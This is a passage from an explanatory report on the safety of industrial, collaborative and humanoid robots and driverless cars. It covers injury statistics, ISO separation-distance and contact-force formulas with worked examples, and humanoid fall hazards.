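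One claim in five was for overexertion. This category includes repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading parts, but also lifting or pushing the robot equipment, so only some of these claims came from the strain of keeping up with a machine. Robots also take over heavy work, a benefit that injury counts don't include. Suresh and colleagues cite German research in which exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4 per cent and disability by 5 per cent.

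The Ohio data and Layne's census together show that being trapped is much more dangerous than being hit. In Ohio, 301 claims came from an object or piece of equipment striking the worker, and 144 from the worker getting caught or compressed. Among the deaths in Layne's census, running machinery caught 25 of the victims, while an object or equipment struck five.

Ohio's annual claims fell by about half over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues plausibly suggest that better safety standards and technology contributed, but they had no reliable employee numbers from which to calculate rates, and the series ends in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted factory work. Service-sector claims appeared to rise, from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, but the increase is too small to be statistically significant. Most of the service-sector claims came from temporary-help agencies, and 98 of those 114 agency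 workers worked in manufacturing. They may have had less training and been less familiar with the machines than permanent staff.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

### How many involved collaborative applications?

Nobody has a reliable figure for injuries caused by collaborative robots. Suresh and colleagues classed 75.7 per cent of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but they counted applications such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding, which conventional industrial robots have done for decades. The percentage may therefore include injuries from conventional robots. Welders were the largest occupation among the claimants.

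In 55 per cent of claims, the description also did not make clear whether the robot was caged. Reviewers identified the robot as uncaged in 31 per cent and caged in 14 per cent. The Ohio figure therefore cannot support the claim that cobots cause three-quarters of robot injuries. The 41 deaths in Layne's study do not show that cobots are safe either, because the study ends in 2017 and cobots were a small share of robots for most of the period it covers.

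### What the counts miss

Counts of robot injuries depend heavily on what the researcher calls a robot. By 2017, NIOSH researchers had identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine. Layne later found 41 over a longer period, but he thinks this figure is probably too low because his search missed cases whose descriptions did not use his keywords.

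For most of this period, researchers had no standard robot code to search for. One code in the national census grouped surgical robots with X-ray machines. The codes were also unreliable for identifying what the victim was doing. They recorded maintenance or cleaning in 11 of Layne's cases, but he found maintenance in 24 by reading the descriptions, partly because the coded category covered only people caught in machinery. The CDC blog post *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that injury databases lack detail on how robot accidents happened, which is the information most needed to prevent more of them.

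The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, revised its codes starting with data for 2023. They now include "Autonomous or robotic system failure" as a contributing factor. This should help, but the code may not cover cases where a robot crushes a technician while following its program exactly. The revision also interrupts the series, so comparisons with earlier years need care.

Many injuries never reach a database. The Ohio insurer does not cover the self-employed, many casual workers or most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. The absence of large employers matters because large manufacturers were among the earliest and heaviest users of robots. Some workers also do not file claims because they fear retaliation, cannot afford to lose work time or do not understand the system. Mental effects are even less visible. Only eight of the Ohio diagnoses were mental,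 behavioural or neurodevelopmental disorders.

The most serious gap is exposure. Suppose ten workers are injured at cobots and 20 at caged robots in a year (invented figures). If the cobot workers spent 100,000 hours near their machines and the others 400,000, the rates are

- cobots: 10 ÷ 100,000 = 10 injuries per 100,000 hours
- caged robots: 20 ÷ 400,000 = 5 injuries per 100,000 hours

The cobots caused half as many injuries in total but twice as many per hour. None of the US studies had the data on hours needed to calculate an hourly rate.

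### Humanoid robots

None of these injury studies identifies a humanoid as the robot involved. This is only weak evidence that humanoids are safe, because few were in use when the researchers collected their data, and a keyword search might not have distinguished them from other robots.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events in human–humanoid collaboration into 12 types. The largest groups are the robot falling onto a person (18 events), a strike by its arm or torso (15) and movements that follow a perception error (13). Other types include startled reactions and conflicts over who moves where, so the 126 events are not a count of injuries. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it does not show how often humanoids hurt people.

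In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including collision avoidance and handling falls, and that safety standards had not kept up with the technology.

On 23 November 2026, NIOSH asked the public for information about humanoid robots at work, with comments due by 22 February 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the agency asked eight basic questions, including which tasks humanoids could do, which hazards matter most, how humanoids' risks and benefits compare with those of other robots, and what tests would show how safe they are in realistic conditions. NIOSH says that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer these questions, because humanoids may walk, handle objects and run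 software that changes after installation.

The request, which proposes no new rules, shows that the US government's specialists have not yet agreed on a list of the main hazards or a way to measure them.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Road researchers do have a measure of exposure, namely miles driven. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, used it to compare the company's cars with human drivers. They took the crashes that Waymo had reported under a federal order and divided by its "rider-only" miles, those with no human driver in the car. They then compared the result with human crash rates from existing research, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting. The calculation is

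reduction = 1 − (Waymo's rate ÷ human rate)

Both rates count crashed vehicles per mile, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, each with its own mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a comparison over 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 per cent lower than that of human-driven vehicles, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent lower. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, the researchers extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and separated 11 types of crash. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly.

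The main objection to the human benchmark is that people may not report minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report them. Researchers therefore adjust the human crash rate upwards, and the result depends on the size of the adjustment. If an adjustment had doubled the human rate (again an invented figure), removing it would shrink an 80 per cent reduction to 60 per cent, so Waymo's crash rate would still be well below the human rate.

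*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Against newer cars with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap. Critics can still object that Waymo's cars and human drivers travel on different streets, at different hours and in different weather.

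*Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides another check, which doesn't require mileage data, by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. If a fleet has become especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, these should form a smaller share of its remaining crashes. The results are consistent with Kusano and colleagues' findings. But the mix of crash types doesn't show how often a company crashes, so the evidence for low overall rates still covers only Waymo. Other companies' cars have caused serious harm. For example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and a Cruise taxi dragged one in San Francisco.

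The evidence is much weaker for deaths than for injuries. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads. At that rate, a fleet would average about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles and have about an even chance of recording none. Over the 170.7 million rider-only miles that Waymo had driven by the end of 2025, the same fleet would still have about a one-in-eight chance of recording no deaths.

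## How are people kept from being struck in a shared space?

Most of the deaths Layne found happened when a robot moving under its own power hit or trapped someone. The traditional way to prevent this is a fence. Without a fence, the robot has to slow down and stop before anyone can reach it, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. This is one of three types of collaboration that IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists from the current ISO standard. The other two are guiding the robot by hand and allowing it to touch people within set limits.

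### Protective stops

A protective stop is a halt triggered by a safety function, for instance when a sensor detects somebody too close. The robot keeps its place in its program and can carry on once the person has left. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, and someone must reset the machine afterwards.

Engineers also distinguish stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the brakes bring the machine to a halt. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered while they slow the machine, and the power is cut once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the power stays on throughout, and the safety system checks that the robot is holding its position. The robot can then restart quickly, which is useful where people often walk in and out.

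### Monitoring speed and separation

The controller repeats four steps many times a second:

1. A sensor detects a person. This is often a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor area and times the reflections.
2. The controller estimates the distance between the person and the nearest part of the robot.
3. It compares that distance with the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time.
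4. If the gap is getting close to the limit, the robot slows down. If the gap falls below the limit, the robot makes a protective stop.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple version with two zones. An inner protective field ends at distance *d*₀ from the robot, and a warning field around it ends at *d*₁. For a person at distance *d*, the robot runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed:

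- *s* = 0 if *d* is at or below *d*₀
- *s* = (*d* − *d*₀) ÷ (*d*₁ − *d*₀) if the person is in the warning field
- *s* = 1 if *d* is at or above *d*₁

If the fields end at 1.2 and 2.2 metres, a person standing 1.7 metres away halves the robot's speed.

### The required distance

The protective separation distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

where

- *v*ₕ is the speed at which the person approaches the robot
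- *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot begins to brake
- *T*ₛ is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill
- *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person
- *B* is the braking distance, which the robot covers during *T*ₛ
- *C* is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand or other body part can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it
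- *Z* is the position uncertainty, the possible error in locating the person and the robot

The person keeps walking during both the reaction time and the stopping time, so *v*ₕ multiplies their sum. The robot's speed multiplies only the reaction time because *B* already includes the distance the robot travels while braking.

This is a compact form of the formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses slightly different names for the same terms and splits *Z* into one margin for sensing the person and another for the robot's position. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that ISO has since moved the separation formulas to Annex L of the second edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (February 2025). That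 annex is normative, so a company claiming to follow the standard has to meet it.

A related standard, ISO 13855:2024, covers how far safeguards such as light curtains must be from a machine. The engineering site Motion and Mechatronics gives its formula as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*. The first term is again an approach speed multiplied by a time, but the formula has no separate term for a machine moving towards the person. The distance must be at least 100 millimetres, and in some cases the approach speed is 2.0 metres per second.

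### A worked example

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, which is a brisk walk and the usual figure in these calculations. The arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The right-hand column doubles the arm's speed and its stopping time.

| Term | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
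| Arm's movement before braking, *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| Braking distance, *B* | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Intrusion allowance, *C* | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainty, *Z* | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Required distance, *S*** | **1.19 m** | **2.22 m** |

More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's walking. The braking distance grows fastest. An arm that slows evenly covers ½*v*ᵣ*T*ₛ while braking, so doubling both its speed and its stopping time quadruples the distance. In the slower case, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the arm are both still moving at full speed.

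The calculation also works in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) starts from the distance that actually separates the person and the robot, and derives the highest speed at which the robot could still stop in time. For an arm that brakes evenly with deceleration *a*, the limit is

*v*ₘₐₓ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C* − *Z*)) − *aT*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

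The arm in the example brakes at about 3.33 metres per second squared. When the person is 1.19 metres away, it may move at 1 metre per second, as before. At 0.8 metres its speed limit is about 0.52 metres per second, and at 0.46 metres it must stop. A system that measures distance continuously can therefore let the arm work slowly near a person, while one that only detects whether somebody has crossed a line must stop it much earlier.

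### Floor space and output

The required distance starts at the edge of the robot's reach. If the arm has a reach of 1 metre and can swing in any direction, the slower version needs a clear circle with a radius of 2.19 metres and an area of about 15 square metres. The faster one needs a radius of 3.22 metres and an area of about 33 square metres. Doubling the speed therefore more than doubles the floor area in which a passer-by's presence will stop the robot.

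Doubling the arm's speed may not raise output much either. As an invented example, suppose each part takes ten seconds, five to move the arm and five to grip and release. The arm finishes 360 parts an hour. At double speed the movement takes 2.5 seconds, so the arm finishes 480 parts an hour, a gain of a third. If people stop the slower arm for 10 per cent of the time, it makes 324 parts an hour. The faster arm makes fewer than that once people stop it for about a third of the time, which is quite possible beside a busy walkway.

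Safety zones can be planned around where people walk. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* describes a system that tracks people with a camera unit and maps the places they occupy most. It then proposes new safety zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space. This is a sensible way to choose where the robot should stand or which way it should swing, but it would not justify shortening the stopping distance, because a visitor who takes an unusual route needs as much protection as everyone else.

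Better prediction may also help. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that standard monitoring stops robots unnecessarily because it treats a person's speed as constant. Their method also accounts for the person's acceleration and calculates how small the gap between person and robot would become if the robot began its worst-case stop immediately. They compared two versions of this controller with a standard monitoring module, in simulations and on a real UR10e, an industrial arm. The second version varied the robot's speed, and its mean deviation from the planned path was 63 per cent smaller than the first version's. That comparison does not include the standard module or measure how many stops a factory would avoid.

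### When the protection fails

**Blocked sensors.** A scanner near the floor detects legs, so it can miss someone who leans over a table into the robot's path. A misplaced pallet can also hide a person from it. The intrusion allowance covers some leaning, but it doesn't account for people the scanner cannot see. To be safe, the robot should treat any area the sensor cannot check as occupied, and stop. The same caution is needed before restarting, as the deaths during maintenance showed. Under this rule, dust and stray packaging will also stop the robot, and staff may be tempted to bypass a scanner that keeps halting production.

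**Fast approach.** The formula protects only people who move no faster than *v*ₕ. Suppose someone runs at the arm in the first example at 3 metres per second. During the 0.4 seconds it takes the arm to react and stop, the runner covers 1.2 metres and the arm 0.25, for a total of 1.45 metres. The gap was only 1.19 metres, so even if the scanner measured the distance perfectly, they collide before the arm has stopped, which the calculation was supposed to prevent. The arm has slowed to about 0.28 metres per second by then, and most of the force of the collision comes from the runner.

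The required distance between a person and a robot arm depends heavily on how fast the person is assumed to approach. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a maximum of 0.8 metres per second, citing the size of the workspace. With the paper's other values and an arm that brakes evenly, the required distance is about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, it would be about 0.53 metres. The paper's controller also pushes the arm away from an approaching hand, more strongly the faster the hand moves. This makes the lower figure more reasonable for a bench experiment, but it would be hard to justify beside a corridor.

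**Learned vision.** A camera with a neural network can distinguish a person from a trolley, which a basic scanner cannot do, but it is hard to show how often such a system fails. Engineers grade safety functions from performance level a to e by how rarely they fail dangerously. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, by the sensor manufacturer SICK, the 2025 standard sets each function's level based on its actual risk, whereas the old standard often required level d for every function.

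An engineer can estimate a scanner's failure rate from the reliability of its parts and how its circuits check each other. A neural network can miss a person even when every part is working, because the person is crouching, half hidden or badly lit. Its failure rate therefore depends on the scenes it encounters, and a good average on test images does not show how it will perform in a particular warehouse. A camera that is not safety-rated can still be used to slow the robot early, provided that a safety-rated sensor can stop the robot without the camera's help.

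These grades don't cover mistaken assumptions about people. If the designer assumes the wrong walking speed, a level d scanner still works just as reliably.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Stopping a robot does not always make it safe, though all of these measures assume it does. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own. Even an ordinary robot arm could halt with a heavy casting over someone's head. The problem is more basic for a humanoid, which stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

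An early version of Digit, the humanoid robot made by the Oregon company Agility Robotics, relied on a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if communication with that controller failed, the robot fell over, "creating new risks not previously accounted for", according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility later moved the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop gently without falling.

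A controlled stop is an improvement, but it needs working motors, a charged battery and a floor that isn't slippery. If a knee motor fails, a controlled stop may be impossible.

The consequences can be serious. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and is about 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres in a fall (a rough guess for a robot of that height), the energy released is

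*E* = *mgh* = 129 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 1,000 joules

That is about 400 times the energy of the 5 kg arm discussed earlier moving at 1 metre per second. A robot that topples like a plank can also hit someone 1.8 metres from its feet. In the worked example, 1.19 metres was far enough from the slower arm, but a person at that distance from a humanoid would be well within its reach if it fell, even if it had been standing still.

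The separation formula has no term for the robot falling over. A designer could add the robot's height to the distance, which would take up much more floor space, or have the robot kneel or sit before anyone gets near. If this halves the height of the robot's centre of mass, it roughly halves the energy of any fall, and the robot cannot topple as far. But the robot can lose its balance on the way down, and the movement takes time, all of which the formula's stopping time would have to include.

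### ISO 25785-1

No finished ISO standard deals with this hazard. ISO explained in its proposal for a new one that its standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, its industrial-robot standards do not cover the risks of moving around, and its service-robot standard does not address industrial settings. None of these standards fully covers a humanoid in a warehouse.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing (ISS, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). In March 2026 the German standards institute began a project to adopt it as a European and German standard (DIN, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider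 vote. In October 2026, Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* still described the standards for humanoids without fences as nowhere near ready.

ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not to homes, so its scope is narrower than the public debate about humanoids. It also excludes robots whose travel a person controls remotely. It deals only with the robot itself, and ISO plans a separate Part 2 on using such robots in a particular application, where many of the hazards of an ordinary robot arm arise.

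Agility is helping to write the standard, and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* says the company proposed it. Few others have as much experience with the problem, but Agility also has a commercial interest in rules that its own design can meet, which is a good reason for the wider review.

### What Agility showed in September 2026

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. According to the company's press release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Both articles compare the movement to cowering.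 Dropping down has a practical advantage because a robot close to the floor has less far to fall.

The video shows that Digit 5 can make this movement in response to a person at least once, in a setting the company chose. It doesn't show how often the robot fails to detect someone, or how it handles two people approaching from different sides. Koetsier similarly criticizes humanoid demonstrations in general for showing what a robot does in ideal conditions and leaving out the rare, messy situations that matter most for safety.

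Agility's Digit 5 humanoid is designed to give visible and audible signals before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which also describes legged humanoids as still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. In this design, an onboard Nvidia computer detects people, and an independent safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection. Agility calls the goal "cooperative safety", meaning the robot works in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers. This is close to what the field usually calls coexistence. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described cooperative safety as a development objective.

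Agility Robotics announced in *Beyond the Hype* in November 2025 that an earlier Digit had passed a field evaluation at one customer's site, carried out by a testing laboratory that OSHA recognises. Inspectors in such evaluations look for mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards. The company calls the robot "regulatory-approved", which is too strong, because OSHA recognises the laboratory rather than the robot, the result applies only to that site, and Agility's deployed humanoids have worked behind barriers. The evaluation does not cover Digit 5 or its kneeling, and no laboratory can certify a robot to ISO 25785-1 until ISO finishes that standard.

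An earlier Digit also had a safety controller whose functions met performance level d, according to Automation World. That rating does not extend to the whole system, because if the vision software misses a person, even a perfectly reliable controller receives no signal to act on. Agility accepts that it needs to measure how its AI fails and to keep checking deployed robots for "model drift", a decline in performance as conditions change. It is contributing to a separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, on the use of AI in safety functions.

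Agility's co-founder told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026). The company's main figure so far is more than 65,000 hours of robot operation. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of hours) would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one failure in 22,000 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million hours this way would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 1,000 days for 150 robots working 20 hours a day, so engineers normally rely on analysis of the design as well. Barriers also kept the robots away from people during the 65,000 hours, which therefore provide little evidence about whether the robots can detect people or kneel in time. Agility expects the first customers to get Digit 5 in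 the first half of 2027.

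## How hard may a robot touch a person?

A worker and a robot cannot be kept apart if they have to handle the same part. Power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below certain limits. The force of an impact depends mainly on the robot's speed and mass, so engineers usually convert the force limit into a speed limit.

Robots built for contact with people tend to have light arms, rounded edges and some way of sensing touch. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the first methods estimated outside forces from changes in motor current and stopped the robot when it touched something. Later methods also limit the robot's speed before contact. Most of them assume that contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when nobody is near. One remedy is to monitor the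 distance to people while they are far away and switch to force limits when they come close.

ISO first published contact limits in 2016, in ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 made force limiting a requirement but put the table of limits in Annex M, which is only informative. A company that claims to follow the standard must limit contact, but it can use other figures if it can justify them. The limits did not change when they moved from ISO/TS 15066 to ISO 10218-2, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of these rules.

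### Bumps and clamping

ISO sets separate limits for brief impacts, which it calls transient contact, and for sustained pressure, typically on a trapped body part, which it calls quasi-static contact. ISO/TS 15066 puts the boundary between the two at half a second.

The same movement can cause either. If the robot at the pump bench hits a worker's hand in mid-air, it knocks the hand aside, but if the hand is resting on the metal clamp, the robot presses it against the clamp.

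### The Mainz pain study

Some evidence for the limits comes from a University of Mainz study, completed in 2014 and funded by DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers (DGUV, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*). They tested 29 body sites in three rounds.

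DGUV's *Pain threshold map* explains the procedure. The researchers held the participant still with supports such as vacuum mattresses and pressed a square plunger, 14 millimetres across with well-rounded edges, against the skin. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second. The participant pressed a button when the feeling of pressure first turned into pain, and the machine recorded the force and the pattern of pressure under the plunger. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.)

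| Site | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Pad of the index finger, non-dominant hand | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |

At each of these sites, the 90th percentile is nearly three times the 10th. The test was also much slower than a collision. The plunger's force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second, so it took 12 to 29 seconds to reach the median for the finger.

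### From pain thresholds to limits

ISO set its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, which means three-quarters of the participants had already reported pain at a lower pressure. A robot that presses right at the limit would hurt most people slightly. ISO's limits depend on the assumption that pain begins well before injury.

The force limits have a weaker basis. The pressure limits for sustained contact came from Mainz, but many of the other figures came from earlier literature. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report on later tests for DGUV, states that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional because ISO had no complete set of verified values when it published them.

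A contact has to meet both limits. The pressure limit matters for small or fairly sharp surfaces, and the force limit for broad, blunt ones. Suppose a body part may bear 100 newtons per square centimetre and 140 newtons in total (these figures are invented). A contact area of half a square centimetre may then carry 50 newtons. Above 1.4 square centimetres, the force limit keeps the maximum at 140 newtons, however large the area.

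ISO allows 140 newtons of sustained force on a hand, although nine in ten of the Mainz participants felt pain in the finger pad by 102 newtons. The ISO limit is higher because it applies to a blunt surface, which spreads the load more than the small plunger used in the Mainz tests.

Recent evidence casts some doubt on this relationship between area and force. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed plungers of three sizes against six sites on the arms and hands of 11 men. The medium plunger, the same size as the one used in Mainz, needed the most force to cause pain at every site. Just above the elbow, the average force that caused pain was 20 newtons for the small plunger, 64 for the medium and 32 for the large. If a larger surface only spread the load, the large plunger should have needed at least as much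 force as the medium one. Lucas and colleagues suspect a shift from pain in the skin to pain in deeper tissue. The sample was small, and the experimenter turned the crank by hand and knew which plunger was in use. Other laboratories should therefore repeat the test before ISO changes its limits.

### The factor of two

The Mainz researchers did not test impacts on people. For transient contact, ISO doubles the limits for sustained contact because older research had found that people tolerate a short load better than a long one. This raises the limits for the hand and chest from 140 to 280 newtons, but the limits for the skull, forehead and face stay the same.

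In Behrens and Pliske's impact tests, a pendulum struck volunteers at gradually increasing speed until they said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up. A later analysis of the Magdeburg tests found that impact limits for blunt contact were between 1.1 and 2.7 times the clamping limits, depending on the body site. Doubling the clamping limit is therefore a fair middle value, but it sets the impact limit too high for some parts of the body. The same analysis proposed an impact limit of 110 newtons for the breastbone, less than half of ISO's 280 newtons for the chest.

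### Deriving the speed limit

Engineers use a simple collision model to turn a force limit into a speed limit. The robot is a mass *m*ᴿ moving at speed *v*, the body part is a mass *m*ᴴ at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring with stiffness *k*. Both masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision, which may differ from what the hand or the robot weighs.

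1. The robot touches the body part and the spring begins to compress. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, *u*. At that moment the compression, and therefore the force, is greatest.
2. Momentum stays the same, so *m*ᴿ*v* = (*m*ᴿ + *m*ᴴ)*u*.
3. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is ½*m*ᴿ*v*² − ½(*m*ᴿ + *m*ᴴ)*u*². Substituting *u* from step 2 simplifies this to ½*μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᴿ + 1/*m*ᴴ. The quantity *μ* is called the reduced mass and is always smaller than either of the two masses.
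4. The missing energy is in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*), so ½*μv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), which gives *F* = *v*√(*μk*).
5. Setting *F* to the highest permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

*v*ₘₐₓ = *F*ₘₐₓ ÷ √(*μk*)

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes ISO's version as assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression and any bounce afterwards does not affect the limit.

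### A hand and a chest

ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying 5 kg would therefore have an effective mass of 15 kg. The limit for a brief blow is 280 newtons for both the hand and the chest.

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
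| Reduced mass | 0.577 kg | 10.9 kg |
| **Highest speed** | **1.35 m/s** | **0.54 m/s** |
| Tissue compression at that speed | 3.7 mm | 11 mm |
| Time from contact to peak force | 4 milliseconds | 33 milliseconds |
| Robot's kinetic energy | 13.6 J | 2.2 J |
| Energy stored in the tissue | 0.5 J | 1.6 J |

With the stiffness in newtons per metre, the speeds are

- hand: 280 ÷ √(0.577 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s
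- chest: 280 ÷ √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s

A robot is allowed to hit a person's hand two and a half times as fast as the chest, even though the hand is stiffer. This is because the hand is light and moves out of the way, so only about 4 per cent of the robot's energy goes into compressing it. The chest has most of the body behind it and absorbs nearly three-quarters of the energy.

The speed limit for the hand depends heavily on the assumed mass of 0.6 kg, which treats the hand as though it could move without the rest of the arm. In the tests from *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* described below, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) used about 2.6 kg to represent a hand and forearm moving together. With that mass, the limit falls by about half, to 0.69 metres per second. The higher limit may be justified if the robot hits the hand from the side while the wrist is loose, but probably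 not if the blow drives the hand back along the forearm.

### Why a clamped hand needs a different calculation

A hand resting on a steel block cannot move away, so the robot must come to a complete stop against it. In the model, this is the same as giving the hand an infinite mass. The reduced mass then rises from 0.577 kg to the robot's full 15 kg. The contact may also last longer than half a second, so the lower limit of 140 newtons applies:

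*v*ₘₐₓ = 140 ÷ √(15 × 75,000) ≈ 0.13 m/s

The speed allowed for a trapped hand is a tenth of that for a free hand. If the robot hit a trapped hand at 1.35 metres per second, all 13.6 joules would go into the tissue, compared with 0.5 joules for a free hand.

Halving the force limit while leaving the hand's mass at 0.6 kg would still give a speed of 0.67 metres per second. At that speed, the model predicts about 710 newtons on a trapped hand, five times the limit. Real tissue stops behaving like a simple spring well below that force, so the figure is only rough, but the speed is clearly too high.

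The calculation also leaves out the motor, which may keep pushing after the robot has stopped. The robot therefore has to detect that it has trapped someone and let go. *SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the robot's motor currents and position sensors to tell a collision from clamping, then either pulls the robot back or opens the gap that has closed on the person. It detected and ended all 72 test contacts, at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second, within 25 to 275 milliseconds, and the forces stayed below the ISO thresholds. This is encouraging, but this type of robot has unusually light moving parts, and 72 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent.

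In the worked example, the force on a free hand peaks after 4 milliseconds, before even the fastest of these reactions. Contact detection can shorten clamping, but only a low enough speed at contact protects against the initial impact.

### Where the rules are too strict or too lax

Zanella and colleagues accept the basic model but criticise several assumptions that engineers make when they use it. Some of these slow the robot for no good reason:

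- **Assuming that every contact is a clamping contact.** Some researchers require the robot's entire kinetic energy to be low enough for the tissue to absorb. This is right for a trapped hand but far too strict for one in open space.
- **Assuming a tiny contact area.** If the real area is larger than the nominal one square centimetre, Zanella and colleagues would raise the permitted force and speed in proportion. By Behrens and Pliske's account, this works only until the force limit takes over.
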